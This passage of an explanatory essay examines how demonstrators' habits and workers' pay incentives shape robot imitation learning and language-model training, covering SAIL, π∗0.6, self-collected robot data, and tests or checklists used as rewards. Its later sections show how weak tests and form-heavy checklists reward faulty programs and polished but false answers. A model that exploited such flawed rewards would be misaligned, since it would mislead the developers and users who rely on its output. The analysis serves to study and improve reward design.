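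MimicGen's copying reduces the number of demonstrators a developer needs, but it gives the habits of those who remain more influence. Copies of a few recordings can make up most of the training data. In a gear-assembly task, more than 850 of the 1,000 generated demonstrations came from three human ones, because copies of these succeeded most often. If the person who made those three held the gear awkwardly, that grip would appear in more than 85 percent of the robot's training data.

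### Running faster than the demonstrator

A robot trained by slow demonstrators can work faster than they did. The simplest way to speed it up is to send it the same movements in less time, but at higher speeds the arm strays from its planned path, reaches positions that were not in the policy's training data, and makes further mistakes. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines several remedies for these errors.

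The policy learns to predict where the robot arm actually went during the demonstration, instead of where the operator told it to go, and a stiffer controller follows that path closely. Each new plan continues smoothly from the last one unless the arm has already strayed too far. The system slows down for complicated movements or when the gripper is about to open or close, and speeds up elsewhere. It also carries out the previous plan while it computes the next, so the arm doesn't have to stop.

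| Simulated task | Success at the original speed | Success with SAIL | Speed relative to the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| Move a can | 97% | 92% | 3.2 times |
| Fit a square nut | 83% | 86% | 1.2 times |
| Stack two blocks | 100% | 98% | 3.5 times |
| Put a mug in a drawer | 68% | 72% | 2.1 times |

On seven tasks with real robots, successful attempts were 1.8 to 3.3 times as fast as the demonstrations. The robot succeeded in all 10 attempts at a baking task but in three of 10 at folding cloth. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues also tried simply running an ordinary policy faster, which did worse on six of the seven tasks. They did not run the real robots at the original speed, so the results don't show how much the extra speed lowered the success rate.

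*DemoSpeedup* (2025) describes a related method that shortens the demonstrations themselves, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to decide how.

These methods make a robot's speed depend less on the worker's. Paying by the minute may lead to slow folding, but the developer can recover some of the lost time later. Speeding up a recording doesn't straighten its path, however, so a robot that learned a detour would take the same detour faster. SAIL also helps least where operators hesitate most. It deliberately slows down around grasps, and it gained only 18 percent on the square nut task, which requires precision.

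### Learning from practice

To outperform its demonstrators, a policy needs a standard other than resemblance to them. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people often settle for an acceptable result on difficult tasks. A beginner steering a simulated lunar lander may be content to land without crashing, however slowly or jerkily. What a person finds acceptable can also change with fatigue. Pay per accepted item likewise encourages people to settle for an acceptable result.

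Their method trains a policy to beat the demonstrations by a margin on a list of costs, such as time or distance from the target. For each cost f, the shortfall is

max(0, α[f(policy) − f(demonstration)] + 1)

where 1/α is the margin. Suppose a demonstration took 40 seconds and α is 0.1. A policy that also takes 40 seconds has a shortfall of 1, one that takes 35 has 0.5, and one that takes 30 or less has none. Slow demonstrations soon stop affecting the policy because it beats them easily, while the best ones continue to push it. But somebody has to write the list. If it includes neither time nor path length, the method puts no pressure on the policy to avoid detours.

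In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence improved a general-purpose robot policy through practice. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. The robot then attempted the task itself. A person labeled each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert took over to correct a mistake.

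The training then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy toward actions that lead to higher rewards. Each time step costs one point, success costs nothing more, and failure brings a large penalty. A separate network, the value function V, predicts the total still to come, so a value of −400 means that the robot should need about 400 more steps. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next N steps with that prediction:

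advantage = rewards during the N steps + V(after) − V(before)

If the prediction improves from −400 to −320 in 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of schedule. If the robot just waits for those 50 steps, the prediction stays at −400 and the advantage is −50. The system labels each action's advantage as positive or negative and trains the policy on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the developers always supply the positive label. Poor movements therefore stay in the data, labeled as poor, whereas a filter would discard them.

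This more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed successfully per hour and at least halved its failure rate, both in making espresso and in folding many kinds of laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without a break and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

This is experimental evidence against the fourth premise as it applies to habits that waste time or cause failures, because practice changed what the robot had learned from people. The company did not trace any particular habit from the demonstrators to the final policy, or compare demonstrators who had worked under different conditions. The reward also depends only on time and success, so a starting position with the hands slightly too high, like the one Zheng noticed, might remain after any amount of this practice.

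People still have a lot of influence over π∗0.6. Every expert correction gets the positive label, whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that experts always correct well. Yet Amin and colleagues note that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive and that even experts' corrections vary in quality. A tired expert's clumsy correction would therefore still get the positive label. The people who label attempts matter too, because if they are in a hurry and approve badly folded shirts, the robot is rewarded for folding badly.

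### Robots that collect their own data

Some tasks need hardly any demonstrations. Hausdörfer and colleagues started with one demonstration, in which a person guided the robot's arm by hand through inserting a part and putting everything back. The robot replayed this until it reached the tight part of the insertion. It then took a random action 80 percent of the time and otherwise moved straight toward the goal, while a safety rule kept it near the right place. Software counted an attempt as successful if the arm ended close enough to its final position in the demonstration. The robot then reset the scene and tried again.

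In about the same time, this produced three to five times as many attempts as a human operator. The researchers compared several combinations of data and training for the LEGO insertion:

| Data | Training | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | Reinforcement learning | 30% |
| Robot's successful attempts, with random actions | Cloning | 20% |
| Robot's attempts, without random actions | Cloning | 84% |
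| All the robot's attempts, with random actions | Reinforcement learning | 94% |

The 20 percent result is expected, because cloning copies the random movements along with the useful ones. Reinforcement learning could use the same exploration to learn what works. Replacing the human operator raised the success rate from 30 to 94 percent. This comparison is the most relevant here because only the source of the data changed.

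The method, combined with ordinary motion planning for the rest of the job, succeeded in an average of 96 percent of trials across four tasks. Planning alone succeeded in 55 percent, and the best policy that learned the whole task from human demonstrations succeeded in 37 percent. The difference between 96 and 37 percent overstates the effect of replacing people, because the policy trained on human demonstrations also had to learn to find, grasp and carry the object. On the shelf-stocking task, planning alone succeeded as often as the full method.

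For insertions like these, an operator's pay or fatigue could matter very little. But the method only works if the goal is a known position and the robot can undo its own work. Folding laundry has no single correct final position, and the robot would need further skills to reliably unfold and scatter the shirts again. One person's choices also still affect what the robot does, because the single demonstration determines how it approaches each object.

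### Feedback from models and automatic tests

Developers of language models can replace raters by having another model compare two answers, usually with written instructions or a checklist. Its choices train the new model just as a person's would. The model doing the comparison is not paid and has no quota to meet, so these incentives should not affect its choices. The choices can still be systematically biased, as when Singhal and colleagues' reward model learned a preference for length from automatically labeled answers.

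People also set the standard that such a model applies. In the system that Narayanan and colleagues built to advise robot operators, language models write the feedback, but experts supplied captioned images of good work and instructions for giving advice. The software also took its limits for jerky or stalled movement from the experts' recordings, so if the experts had hesitated a lot, those limits would have allowed more hesitation from the operators.

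Automatic tests score programs without human judgment. A developer runs a model's program on inputs with known outputs and gives a reward of 1 if every output is right and 0 otherwise. Under the formula for the ideal policy, the odds of one answer over another change only if their rewards differ. Two programs that both pass therefore keep their original odds relative to each other, even if one is faulty.

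Suppose that of every 100 programs a model writes, 20 are correct, 5 are faulty but pass the tests, and 75 fail. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, training almost eliminates the failing programs but keeps the four-to-one ratio of correct programs to faulty ones that pass. Correct programs therefore rise from 20 percent of the model's output to about 80 percent, but faulty programs that pass rise from 5 percent to about 20 percent. An engineer who trusts the tests will accept about four times as many faulty programs per 100 written.

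A mistaken test does more harm. If it rejects a correct answer and accepts a wrong one, training to its limit at the same β divides the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 22,000. In practice, training stops before that limit, but weak tests still do damage, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded programs for passing only two simple tests.

### The people who write the tests

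Developers still buy a great deal of human work from companies such as Mercor and Scale AI, but some of it has shifted from giving answers to defining what makes an answer good. Katya, for example, wrote checklists as well as replies.

A checklist can affect a model far more than a single answer or rating, because a developer can use it to score thousands of answers. The workers who write checklists also respond to pay and deadlines. Criteria about headings, tone or length take little time to write, while criteria about accuracy may require research. A worker whose pay depends on the number of accepted checklists therefore has a reason to write mostly criteria about form.

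Suppose a checklist awards seven points for form and three for accuracy, and the reward is the share of points earned. A polished but false answer gets 0.7. A plain, accurate answer with two points for form gets 0.5. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the false answer over the accurate one by e², or about 7.4, even though no rater preferred the false answer and nobody copied it from a demonstration.

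Mercor pays experts well on average, but experts who write checklists can still face pressure to hurry when a developer pays their vendor per task. The complaints about Scale AI's Bulba Experts program suggest that expert work can be very poor, but they concerned workers' submissions in general and don't show how often checklists or tests contain errors.

Robot developers make similar choices when they define success. For π∗0.6, an attempt to fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts succeeded if the robot folded the item and stacked it in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. Whoever writes such a rule decides whether a crooked sleeve counts as a failure, and the people who label the attempts decide how strictly to apply it.

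Quality is easier to check when people write checklists and tests instead of rating outputs, because there are fewer items to review. If two people each spend an hour reviewing each of 1,000 checklists, the review takes 2,000 hours. Repeating a million ratings at three minutes each would take 50,000 hours. Careful review could catch many of the errors that a poor pay rule encourages, provided the reviewers also have time to check the facts.

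A developer could measure how the method of payment affects this work. It would randomly assign authors to be paid by the hour or per accepted checklist for the same set of tasks, train one model on each group's checklists, and have independent experts check both models' answers for accuracy.
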